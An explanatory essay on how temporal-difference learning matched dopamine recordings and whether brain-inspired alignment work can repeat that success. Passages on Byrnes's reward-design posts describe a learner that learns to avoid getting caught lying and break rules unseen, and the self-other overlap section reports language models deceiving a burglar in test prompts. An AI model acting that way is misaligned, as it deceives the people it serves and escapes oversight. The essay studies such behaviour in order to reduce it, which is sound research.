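# Whether alignment research can recreate the conditions of the exchange between reinforcement learning and neuroscience

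## What reinforcement learning and neuroscience gave each other

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. The system acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts what it does next, without being shown the correct action. The reward function is the rule that sets this number. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use the term "reinforcement learning". According to the encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024), psychologists usually mean the way animals and people learn from rewards and punishments which choices to make, and neuroscientists mean the brain circuit that uses reward information to guide later choices.

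The shared name reflects a real exchange. In the mid-1990s, a few theorists noticed that an algorithm from machine learning described, in some detail, the firing of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals from cells in the midbrain to many other regions. Ideas and data have passed between the two fields ever since, and Collins describes this as a rare case in which borrowing across fields benefited both. The exchange has also impressed alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Following the algorithm through a small example makes it easier to see why.

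### The temporal-difference error

Reward often comes long after the action that produced it. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the fatal mistake on move 12, and a program that learns only from the final result has to store the whole game and then work out which moves caused the loss. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by updating a prediction of future reward from the next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. If a position that looked even leads to one that looks lost on the next move, the program can lower its estimate of the earlier position right then.

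The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

A state is the learner's situation at a given moment, including everything that affects future reward. V(current state) is the learner's prediction of all the reward still to come, and V(next state) is the same prediction made one step later. The reward received between the two states is r. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a unit of reward counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later; at γ = 1, delay makes no difference. The error, δ (delta), is the new estimate of the current state's value, r + γV(next state), minus the old estimate, V(current state). It is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

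The learner then adds a fraction of δ, called the learning rate, to V(current state). Niv (2009) explains in *Reinforcement learning in the brain* why this leads to good predictions. When predictions are correct, the reward expected now equals, on average, the reward about to arrive plus the discounted reward expected after that. When predictions are wrong, this equality fails somewhere, and δ measures the gap. Neuroscientists generally speak of a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted a moment before, which the equation expresses exactly.

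Suppose a light comes on, a short pause follows, and then one unit of juice arrives. The learner starts with no expectations, so every V is 0. It attaches predictions only to the light and the pause, so V stays at 0 before the light and after the juice, however long the training lasts. With γ = 1, the table gives r + V(next state) − V(current state) at each moment.

| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, no juice |
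|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Pause begins | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Before learning, only the juice produces an error, because nothing predicted it. With a learning rate of one half, that error raises V for the pause to 0.5 after the first trial. On the second trial, the step from light to pause also produces an error of 0.5, which raises V for the light to 0.25. On the third trial, the light produces an error of 0.25 as soon as it comes on. The prediction continues to move backwards from the juice until V is 1 for both the light and the pause. The juice then produces no error, and the light produces an error of 1 because nothing predicted it. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, δ is −1 when the juice was due, although nothing visible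 happens then.

### The same pattern in dopamine neurons

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski simulated almost exactly this task in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (1996). In their version, the light came on at step 41 of each trial and one unit of reward followed at step 54, except on every fifteenth trial, when they withheld the reward. They used no discounting. Over about 60 trials, the largest error moved from step 54 to step 41, and the trials without reward produced a sharp negative error at the step where the reward should have come. They compared these results with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys, which the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had already published.

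The recordings had been hard to interpret. When a monkey reached into a box unprompted and touched a morsel of food, more than 80% of the recorded neurons fired at the touch. When the box's door regularly opened first, 77% fired at the opening and did not respond to the food. Another of Schultz's experiments suggests that dopamine neurons do not fire at everything that predicts reward. One light showed the monkey which of two levers to press, and a second light signaled it to press. If the second light came exactly one second after the first, the trained monkey's neurons did not respond to it. If the gap varied between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, they did. The second light predicted juice in both versions, but its exact timing was predictable only in the first, and δ is sensitive to that difference. The simulation by Montague and colleagues reproduced both outcomes, which makes it better evidence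 than the match in the simplest task alone.

A year later, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed the three cases from the worked example in recordings from a single neuron. Before training, the neuron fired just after an unexpected drop of juice. After training, it fired at the light and not at the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neuron's firing fell below its background rate at the time the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light, though no other event marked that moment. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so a dip below background represents a negative error. Between 55 and 80% of dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons' output carries an error in the prediction of reward. Until then, Niv recounts, the dominant view had been that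 dopamine signaled reward itself.

The theory did not fit the data perfectly. Montague and colleagues had predicted that if the juice came early, the neurons would fire at the new time and fall silent at the old one. A note in the 1997 paper reports an experiment in which the neurons did fire at the new time when juice came half a second early, but the dip at the old time appeared only when juice came late. The theory also needs an internal clock that marks how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps one, and they assumed a separate signal for each time step. The two papers established a close match between the pattern of errors and the pattern of firing, but left open how the brain arrives at the predictions.

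### Traffic in both directions

The algorithm that fitted the monkey data so well had come from the study of animals. By the late 1960s psychologists knew that an animal does not learn from every pairing of a cue with a reward. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because it already expected the food. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation in which learning is proportional to the gap between what the animal predicted and what it got. Their rule accounted for many results, but Niv notes that it ignored the timing of events within a trial and could not explain why a cue that predicts another cue becomes attractive too, as money does for people.

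Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and his doctoral adviser Andrew Barto, a computer scientist, removed both limits during the 1980s. They added the term γV(next state) in the equation above. Without it, the error is r − V(current state), essentially the Rescorla–Wagner error. The added term lets a rise in expected reward drive learning just as reward itself does, at every moment within a trial. The method drew on optimal control as well as psychology. Engineers in that field had independently reached similar rules, and their mathematics supplied conditions under which such learning arrives at correct predictions.

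The papers of 1996 and 1997 then brought the algorithm back to biology. The result has held up well enough that in 2017 Schultz and Peter Dayan, a theorist who co-wrote both papers, shared the Brain Prize with the psychiatrist Ray Dolan, who had used brain scans to find similar error signals in people. *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) tells that story and quotes Dayan's view that no other area of neuroscience has brought theorists and experimenters together so fruitfully.

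Computer scientists meanwhile kept changing the algorithm. One later version, distributional reinforcement learning, learns the range of possible rewards and not only their average. If a cue brings one unit of juice half the time and nothing otherwise, standard temporal-difference learning settles on a prediction of 0.5. A distributional learner keeps many predictions, each with its own bias. A prediction that positive errors change three times as strongly as negative ones settles at 0.75, and one with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. With enough predictions, the learner can reconstruct the whole spread of outcomes. Agents built this way did markedly better on a standard set of Atari video games.

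In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues asked whether dopamine neurons work like this too. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson describe the test in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (2020). Their group at the AI company DeepMind analysed a Harvard laboratory's recordings from mice that received unpredictable amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron they found the neutral point, the amount of water at which its firing neither rose nor fell, which should match the neuron's own prediction. If all the neurons carried the same error, they would share the same neutral point, but their neutral points differed by more than noise could explain. Neurons that responded more strongly to positive errors also had higher neutral points, as the distributional theory requires, and the researchers could reconstruct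 a close copy of the actual spread of rewards from the firing rates alone. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar diversity in single neurons of the primate cortex, outside the dopamine system.

Researchers are still testing the theory, and some of their results go against it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces part of the calculation to particular connections. When the experimenters stimulated one type of cell in a region that receives dopamine, the dopamine neurons responded with something close to γV(next state) − V(current state), with γ below 1. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the time between rewards governs how fast animals learn from each one. In simple tasks, the standard theory leaves the learning rate as a free parameter, so it doesn't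 predict this relationship. Collins considers the evidence for dopamine as a teaching signal still strong, but adds that dopamine neurons are less uniform than researchers once thought and carry more than prediction errors.

Over half a century, reinforcement learning and neuroscience have contributed to each other, but unequally. Machine learning got its founding idea from experiments on animal behaviour, before anyone had connected that idea with dopamine. Neuroscience got an exact quantity to look for in the 1990s and a refined one in 2020. It is harder to identify what AI gained from the dopamine work. The distributional algorithm already existed and worked in 2020, and the benefit that Dabney and Kurth-Nelson name for AI is greater confidence that the field is on the right track.

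### What alignment researchers hope to repeat

That imbalance matters for alignment, because alignment researchers want the study of the brain to help with the design of machines. Designers of a system that learns from reward have to express what they want as a reward function, and where the function differs from what they intended, the system learns what the function rewards. People also learn from reward, and most of them come to care about honesty, or about other people. Some alignment researchers hope that brain science can explain how a learner comes to have values, and how to shape them, as precisely as the temporal-difference error explained a burst of firing in dopamine neurons. The dopamine result does not supply that explanation, so they are hoping for a second success of the same kind on a harder question. The temporal-difference equation takes the reward, r, as given, and the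 theory explains what a learner does with rewards once it has them. Collins lists the question of what an animal's reward function actually is among those that the field has mostly taken for granted.

Accounts of the first success attribute much of it to luck. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson call it fortuitous that some researchers in the 1990s knew the latest work in both fields, and Gadye writes of Dayan's "chance connection" with Schultz's recordings. Luck can't be arranged, so people who want to repeat the success look to the circumstances around it. They usually credit four: shared data, namely recordings that theorists could use to test their equations; joint laboratories, where people from both fields worked together daily in one building or on one budget; patient funders, who paid for years without demanding early results or products; and bridging venues, the meetings, courses and workshops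 designed to bring the two fields together.

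## What brain-inspired alignment research is trying to do

Brain-inspired alignment research draws its theories, methods or data from neuroscience. Only some of it resembles the dopamine case. Steven Byrnes's account of innate drives and a proposal called shard theory both try to explain how a learner comes to care about some things and not others, and each describes a process that could run in a brain or a machine, as temporal-difference learning can. Most other projects use neuroscience without explaining where values come from, for instance by training AI systems on brain recordings or copying the features of animal vision that make it hard to fool.

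### Where the reward comes from

Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything it does during the animal's lifetime. The other, centred on the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards that shape this learning. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the learning part to a neural network that starts with random weights. It calls the hardwired part the steering subsystem because it determines what the network has to learn.

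Byrnes wants to know what produces the reward r in the temporal-difference equation. He holds that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. A "brain-like AGI", his term for a machine that matches human abilities using algorithms similar to the brain's, would also need a reward function, and nobody knows what its programmers should write. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes urges other researchers to work on this problem, which he considers much harder than aligning today's language models.

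A companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), explains why Byrnes expects ordinary reward functions to fail. Nearly all of them depend only on what an observer could see of the system's actions and their effects on the world. Such a function can penalise a lie only if someone catches it, so "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" produce the same training signal. Byrnes expects a capable learner to learn the second and to look for chances to break the rules unseen.

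Yet many people stay honest when nobody can check. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain's reward function also responds to thoughts. In his example, genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view and produces a negative reward, but they can't build one that directly detects the belief that an unseen spider is nearby. If the reward depended on sight alone, closing your eyes would make you feel better. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a predictor between its learned thoughts and its reward circuits. The predictor learns which thoughts accompany a visible spider and sets off the same negative reward when similar thoughts occur later. Similarly, a circuit that responds to a friend's presence can come to respond to the thought of a friend who is far away.

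Byrnes derives two social rewards from this arrangement. Sympathy Reward is positive when a person thinks a friend is feeling pleasure, and negative when the friend seems to be suffering. Approval Reward comes from the same circuit when the friend is thinking about that person. People can also get a little Approval Reward by imagining how someone they admire would react to them, and Byrnes suspects many do so thousands of times a day. He identifies this habit with pride, so someone who takes pride in honesty has a reason not to lie even in private.

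In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers gave an AI both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward alone worries him, because a powerful AI might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by giving the AI something like a self-image to live up to. To install them, programmers would have to locate the AI's internal concepts of human emotions and connect these concepts to the reward function. They would also have to make sure the AI uses the concepts when it deals with people, and let people judge its work.

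Praise rewards seeming honest as well as being honest, and seeming honest is easier to learn. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He believes this is how some people, himself included, come to take pride in getting things right and telling others about them. He is unsure how the brain gets from curiosity to honesty with others, and he admits the resulting AI design looks convoluted. He also worries that human decency may depend on a slim chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful machine would not face. After arguing both sides, he concludes that pride can survive such an imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

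The theory needs a neuroscientific description of the circuits that produce social rewards, and Byrnes published a sketch of them in 2024. A full model of human emotions would also help, but none exists. Byrnes now plans to compare his ideas with personality research, assuming that people share the same innate drives in different strengths. Nobody can test the complete plan on an AI yet, because the kind of AI it is meant for doesn't exist.

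### Values as learned habits

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is mainly about what happens after a reward arrives. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary published that year by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates the brain's reward circuits. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, so that they come to mind more readily in similar situations. Machine-learning researchers call this strengthening step credit assignment. Repeated often enough, the process creates what Pope and Turner call a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. In their view, human values are made of shards.

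If they are right, a learner need not adopt its reward function as its goal. Two learners with identical reward functions could end up with different values because they were thinking about different things when the rewards came. Byrnes accepts part of this. He points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because their learned values make them not want to become addicted, even though their innate reward function would score the drug well. But he treats the reward function as the designer's most important choice, while shard theory gives more weight to the setting in which each reward arrives.

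Shard theory has gaps as a theory of people. *Shard theory – is it true for humans?*, a review on the Alignment Forum, compares it with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a cue or an action with a reward. But the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. Someone who becomes a vegetarian on principle, for example, changes many habits at once without a separate reward for each. Many human values also show heritable differences between individuals, which a theory that derives values mainly from experience has to explain. Byrnes's theory can explain them more easily, since innate drives may differ in strength.

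Shard theory may describe machines better than people. A commenter on *Shard theory – is it true for humans?* accepts it for networks that learn by reinforcement, but rejects it for people and for future human-level AI, which they expect to be more than a collection of learned habits. Unlike the temporal-difference error, neither shard theory nor Byrnes's theory yet predicts how strongly a particular neuron should fire at a particular moment.

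### The NeuroAI roadmap

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to build or understand AI, and AI to understand the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways it might make AI safer. Its table sorts eight proposals by the kind of safety they would improve. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs. Specification means getting a system to do what its designers meant, and assurance means being able to check that it does. Simulation covers attempts to copy a human mind along with whatever makes it safe.

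| Proposal | What it would involve | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Model how brains process sights and sounds, find out what makes them reliable, and copy it | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train a model on brain activity and behaviour, then run it in a virtual body | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the activity of its cells | Simulation |
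| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing probabilistic models of human thought | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Train AI systems further so that their internal activity resembles people's | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI in stages modelled on natural evolution | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain learns to optimise, including its reward functions | Specification |
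| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Examine the inside of AI systems with methods from brain research | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues describe many of these proposals as embryonic. They assess sensory systems in the most detail. A "digital twin" of a sensory system is a model that predicts how its neurons respond to a given sight or sound. Researchers can probably build good ones for laboratory animals with current technology, but extending them to humans is more speculative. Predictions improve only steadily as data grows exponentially, and the number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 1.6 years with imaging but only about every five years with electrodes.

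Even a good recording may not make an AI system more robust. Mineault and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier to match the internal activity of another network, which stood in for a brain. The classifier became better at resisting adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes. Adding noise to the activity shrank the benefit and eventually removed it, and real brain recordings are noisy. They also object that most studies compare brain-trained networks with ordinary ones, when a fair comparison would use networks with the best conventional defences. They conclude that brain data offer a rather narrow direct path to robustness, but they are more hopeful that understanding perception will inspire new algorithms.

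Mineault and colleagues cite a workshop that rated whole-brain simulation potentially the most useful neuroscience approach to AI safety and also the least feasible. Embodied digital twins are meant to be more practical, because they would imitate behaviour and recorded brain activity without reproducing every circuit. Some early evidence comes from rats. Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat like a real one, and the network's activity resembled activity in the real rats' brains. Copying people could also copy their aggression and hunger for power, so Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selected strengths, such as reliable perception and the capacity for cooperation.

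They make several proposals because they doubt that studying the brain at any one level of detail would be enough. The proposal closest to the dopamine work is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces or increases. This overlaps with Byrnes's question about where rewards come from. It is also among the more conceptual proposals, which the document puts after the more concrete ones.

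### Experiments with brain data and empathy

A few groups have tried to train AI systems on brain recordings. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used scans of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral or immoral each action was. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers trained four small language models on the scans, on a standard test of moral judgement called ETHICS, or on both. They then measured each model's "brain score", the correlation between the brain activity predicted from the model and the actual activity in held-out scans.

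Karpov and colleagues found no significant improvement after 450 training runs. Training on ETHICS and the scans together changed one model's brain score from 0.217 to 0.213 and the largest model's from 0.271 to 0.273. Adding the scans did not make moral judgements any better than training on ETHICS alone did. The models also predicted activity in the relevant brain regions no better than in visual regions, which served as a control. All four models had fewer than a billion parameters and the scans came from a single experiment, so the result is weak evidence against the approach in general. The researchers call for more data on moral reasoning.

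Newer experiments show that researchers can change how well a model matches brain activity, at least for language. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training a speech model on scans from several people cut the data needed from each new participant to a fifth. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes training language models to match brain activity less well. For one such model, the match fell significantly in six participants, with no significant loss in its ability to model language. "Brain alignment" in these papers means a statistical resemblance to brain activity, which a model can have without pursuing what its designers intend.

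Brain signals can also serve as the reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder detected the electrical response that a person's brain produces when they notice an error, and the learner received this as extra feedback. With signals from nearly all of the 12 participants, the learner improved faster than one that received only occasional rewards from the task. The method gives people a new way to express approval or disapproval, but it doesn't explain how a learner comes to have values.

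Another experiment used no brain data but borrowed an idea from some neuroscientists, who think that empathy depends on overlap between how the brain represents oneself and how it represents others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create such an overlap in language models. They told each model that it wanted to steal a valuable object and that a burglar named Bob wanted it too. Bob then asked which of two rooms held the object. The other room held a cheap object, and sending Bob there counted as deception.

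They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts for training. In one, the model was told that it wanted to steal an item and had to suggest a room to itself; in the other, it was told that Bob wanted the item and had to suggest a room to him. Training reduced the difference between the model's internal activity at one chosen layer on the two prompts. The table gives the share of deceptive answers.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training | After training, in a new treasure-hunt scenario |
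|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob almost every time in the treasure hunt, so the training generalised well in the two larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. The trained models still distinguished between self and other. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always reported correctly where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

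These large effects have a fairly simple explanation. A thief advising itself would name the room with the valuable object, so a model that handles Bob's question like its own will tell Bob the truth. The training could work this way even if the theory of human empathy were wrong. The experiment therefore supports a method for reducing one kind of deception, but provides little evidence about how people come to be honest.

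### Do language models learn enough like brains?

Language models are an awkward test case for any theory of reward because they learn mainly by imitation. In the longest stage of training, they predict the next word of existing text, which supplies the right answer every time. Reinforcement learning comes later and may provide only a single score for a long attempt. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took up half of the computing power used in training, it might contribute only 0.01% of the information. *RL in Name Only?* argues that, under the usual assumptions, this later stage hardly needs the methods of reinforcement learning, partly because the model's "state" is just the text so far. If people's values develop from a lifetime of rewards, a theory of that process may explain little about such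 systems.

Byrnes can accept this, since he designed his theory for machines that learn more as brains do. But that means today's most capable systems can't test the theory very well. Some readers of his post responded differently, suggesting that the amount of information may be a poor guide to what matters for alignment. One commenter observed that facts about a particular bakery add information to a model without affecting its goals, whereas a small change to its goals could matter a great deal. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that imitation shapes goals as well. In his view, imitation keeps language models within a roughly human range of behaviour, and reinforcement learning gradually pushes them towards the ruthless pursuit of a high score. If so, theories of reward will become more relevant to language models as companies use more reinforcement learning.

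There is also evidence from inside the models that different kinds of training can lead to similar calculations, though they don't always. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement-learning tasks within its prompt. Its internal activity contained signals that closely matched temporal-difference errors, although it had been trained only to predict the next word. Altering these signals changed the model's later calculations of error and value. But when Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a similar type of network on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments, it learned a strategy that fitted none of the standard reinforcement-learning accounts. It stored intermediate results in its memory and retrieved them when it had to decide.

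*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) is the closest parallel to the dopamine recordings. Xu and colleagues looked for two kinds of "neuron", meaning single numbers in a model's internal state. "Value neurons" indicate how likely the model is to reach a correct answer, and "dopamine neurons" indicate how much that likelihood has just changed. To find the value neurons, they trained a small separate network to predict success from the model's internal state, then removed the inputs it relied on least. The network could still predict success from fewer than 1% of the neurons. Switching off the top 1% in a single layer reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to 20%, averaged over the four layers they tried. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

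To find the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution many times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct endings served as V, and the change in V from one paragraph to the next served as the temporal-difference error. A small set of neurons again carried most of the signal. One peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. The researchers then used the signal to choose among four possible continuations after each paragraph. Average accuracy across three models was 72%, compared with 67% for the best alternative method.

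The resemblance to a monkey's dopamine neurons is real but limited. Xu and colleagues switched off some of the model's neurons, but they call the resulting evidence preliminary because those neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large values, and removing those might damage a model for other reasons. The model's connections stay fixed while it answers, so the signal tracks its progress but the model doesn't learn from it, whereas dopamine is thought to drive learning. The researchers also defined reward in advance as a correct answer, so their experiment can't show how a learner comes to value anything else.

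## A precise theory and recordings that could test it

The theorists behind the dopamine result had less to work with in the 1990s than an experimenter's files, and the published papers show fairly exactly what they had. "Shared data" is therefore a misleading name for the condition that people list first when they explain the result. The recordings came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Fribourg, Switzerland, which had made them for other reasons. His autobiographical essay *Wolfram Schultz*, published by the Society for Neuroscience, explains how he came to make them.

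### From a food box to a prediction error

Schultz set out to study movement. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and struggle to move, so he expected these neurons to fire when a monkey moved. The changes in firing he found were small, and they mostly disappeared once he controlled the monkeys' movements better. At a conference in 1978 he said he was worried that his task contained too many signals and movements, and the neuroscientist Susan Iversen suggested a simpler, more natural one. He built a box with a small door that sprang open. The monkey let go of a key, reached inside and ate a raisin or a piece of apple.

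Less than a tenth of a second after the door opened, most of the dopamine neurons fired a few extra impulses. In the ventral tegmental area, one of the two regions where Schultz recorded, more than 90% did. The burst could have reflected alertness, the sight or sound of the door, the start of the reach or the prospect of food, and separating these possibilities took years.

Ranulfo Romo, who joined the laboratory in 1985, helped to rule some of them out. He and Schultz covered the box so that the monkey could reach in whenever it liked but couldn't see inside, and they stuck the food to a wire that registered touch. With no cue to signal the food, the neurons fired when the monkey touched the food but not when it touched a bare wire, so neither the movement nor the touch could explain the burst. Schultz's wife, Gerda, suggested the German word *Anreiz*, or incentive, and for a while the group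 thought in those terms. A related idea survives as "incentive salience", the view that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive. In *Deep and beautiful. The reward prediction error hypothesis of dopamine*, Colombo (2013) calls it arguably the most prominent alternative to the prediction-error theory.

It was harder to explain why the same neurons ignored the food if the door had opened first. Tomas Ljungberg, who had experience in animal conditioning, proposed starting with a signal that meant nothing to the monkey, so that the group could watch the learning from the beginning. They replaced the door with a small light and the food with drops of apple juice from a computer-controlled valve. The neurons soon fired at the light. After thinking about this over a weekend, Schultz asked Ljungberg whether he had ever lined up the recordings with the arrival of the juice. The group had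 been looking at the wrong moment. A couple of hours later, Ljungberg reported that the recordings they already had showed the response moving from the juice to the light as the monkey learned.

Schultz and Ljungberg found the pause by accident. One morning in the summer of 1989, they were telling each other jokes and failed to notice that the monkey was making mistakes. The monkey got no juice after a mistake, and each time the neurons fell silent for a couple of hundred milliseconds, exactly when the juice would have come. They then withheld the juice on correct trials and saw the same pause. Neurons don't normally respond to events that fail to happen. Schultz concluded that these neurons responded to how unpredictable a reward was, which explained the pause, the burst at unexpected juice and the lack of response to expected juice.

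Schultz still had no idea what the brain would do with such a signal. In 1993, on a short sabbatical in Cambridge, he asked Tony Dickinson, a psychologist who had written a book on animal learning. Dickinson showed him half a page in an undergraduate textbook on the Rescorla–Wagner rule, under which learning depends on surprise. Schultz recognised the behaviour of his neurons in the rule, though as an experimentalist he was wary of calling a reward an "error".

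Dickinson also suggested a stricter test, in which a second stimulus was added to one that already predicted the juice. The monkeys' licking showed that, like rats before them, they learned nothing about the added stimulus, and their dopamine neurons did not respond to it. When juice unexpectedly followed that stimulus, the neurons fired. Schultz's group published these results in 2001. Unlike the experiments with the food box and the light, the idea for this one came from the theory. In 2013 another group stimulated dopamine neurons just as a fully predicted reward arrived, when the neurons would normally have stayed quiet, and the animals learned. That result is better evidence that the signal causes learning than any recording could be.

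### Who made the match

The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains the neurons' response to juice but only part of their response to cues. In Schultz's task with two lights and two levers, the response moved from the juice to the later light, and then to the earlier one. Temporal-difference learning can produce that movement, but the Rescorla–Wagner rule can't, because it computes a single error at the end of each trial.

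Accounts differ about who noticed this. The British Neuroscience Association credits Peter Dayan, then at the Salk Institute. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* credits Dayan and Read Montague together. In Gadye's version, Dayan was already looking for a prediction error in the real world when he came across Schultz's data, which he called "perfect".

Montague (2018), in *Connecting Mind and Brain in a Computational Age*, remembers a different starting point. When he arrived at Salk in 1990, his and Dayan's job was to find out what information the brain's most widely branching systems, including the dopamine system, carry. They began with Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire together. A 1984 study of sea snails had found that firing together was neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple kind of learning, which needed a further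 input. In 1993 Montague, Dayan and their colleagues proposed a rule in which that input carries a prediction error. They therefore had their own reasons for describing the signal and its purpose, and the activity of Schultz's neurons matched their description.

Schultz says he got the idea of prediction error from Dickinson, and he credits Montague, Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski with reporting in 1996 that his results matched temporal-difference learning. But he also remembers showing a diagram of them in 1995 to Richard Sutton, who had helped invent the algorithm. Sutton told him he was holding some genuine truth in his hands.

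The notes to the 1997 review by Schultz and colleagues list a 1992 conference abstract by the Salk group and similar interpretations by other theorists from 1994 and 1995. Andrew Barto, Sutton's collaborator, co-wrote the 1995 one, which appeared in a book directly after a chapter by Schultz's group. Most of the disagreement disappears if the prediction error and the temporal-difference match count as separate discoveries. Schultz reached the prediction error through psychology, while the Salk group reached the temporal-difference account through computation, with others close behind. Despite the group's early start, Montague recalls seven rejections before the 1996 paper appeared, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013).

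### What the theorists could see

The 1996 paper by Montague and colleagues contains three figures of neurons firing, all reproduced with permission from papers that Schultz's group published in 1990 and 1993. In the acknowledgements, they thank a colleague for access to results from ongoing experiments on decision-making, but they don't mention any recordings from Schultz. They may also have talked to him, but the comparison they published needed only the printed figures.

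In those figures, each row of dots shows one trial and each dot one impulse, so a reader can see roughly when a neuron fired and when it stopped. That was enough detail to check the theory's predictions that the error would be positive, zero or negative at particular moments. The theorists checked whether the firing rose, stayed level or fell at those moments, but did not fit an equation to the impulses. Montague says that proper quantitative tests came only in 2005, from Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher.

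Detailed publication enabled the match of the 1990s, rather than shared datasets in the sense of files. A graph that averaged firing over several seconds, or mixed correct trials with mistakes, would have blurred a pause of a fifth of a second. One of the reproduced figures shows a neuron on trials where the monkey chose the wrong lever, which another experimenter might have discarded.

Schultz later joined Dayan and Montague to write the 1997 review. Together they could discuss the experiment in which early juice left no dip at the usual time, which his laboratory had described only in a conference abstract. Working directly with the experimenter therefore gave the theorists a failed prediction, as well as more support, that they could not have got from the printed figures.

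### Three learners and one reward

The second match, in 2020, did depend on files. It concerned distributional reinforcement learning, which keeps many predictions instead of one. Suppose a machine pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. After each payment, a learner moves its prediction, V, by a fraction of the error. Call this fraction α⁺ when the payment is higher than predicted and α⁻ when it is lower. V stops drifting when the upward and downward moves cancel out on average:

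½ × α⁺ × (10 − V) = ½ × α⁻ × V, which gives V = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

| Learner | α⁺ : α⁻ | Settles at | Error if the machine then pays 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 : 3 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
| Neutral | 1 : 1 | 5 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 3 : 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

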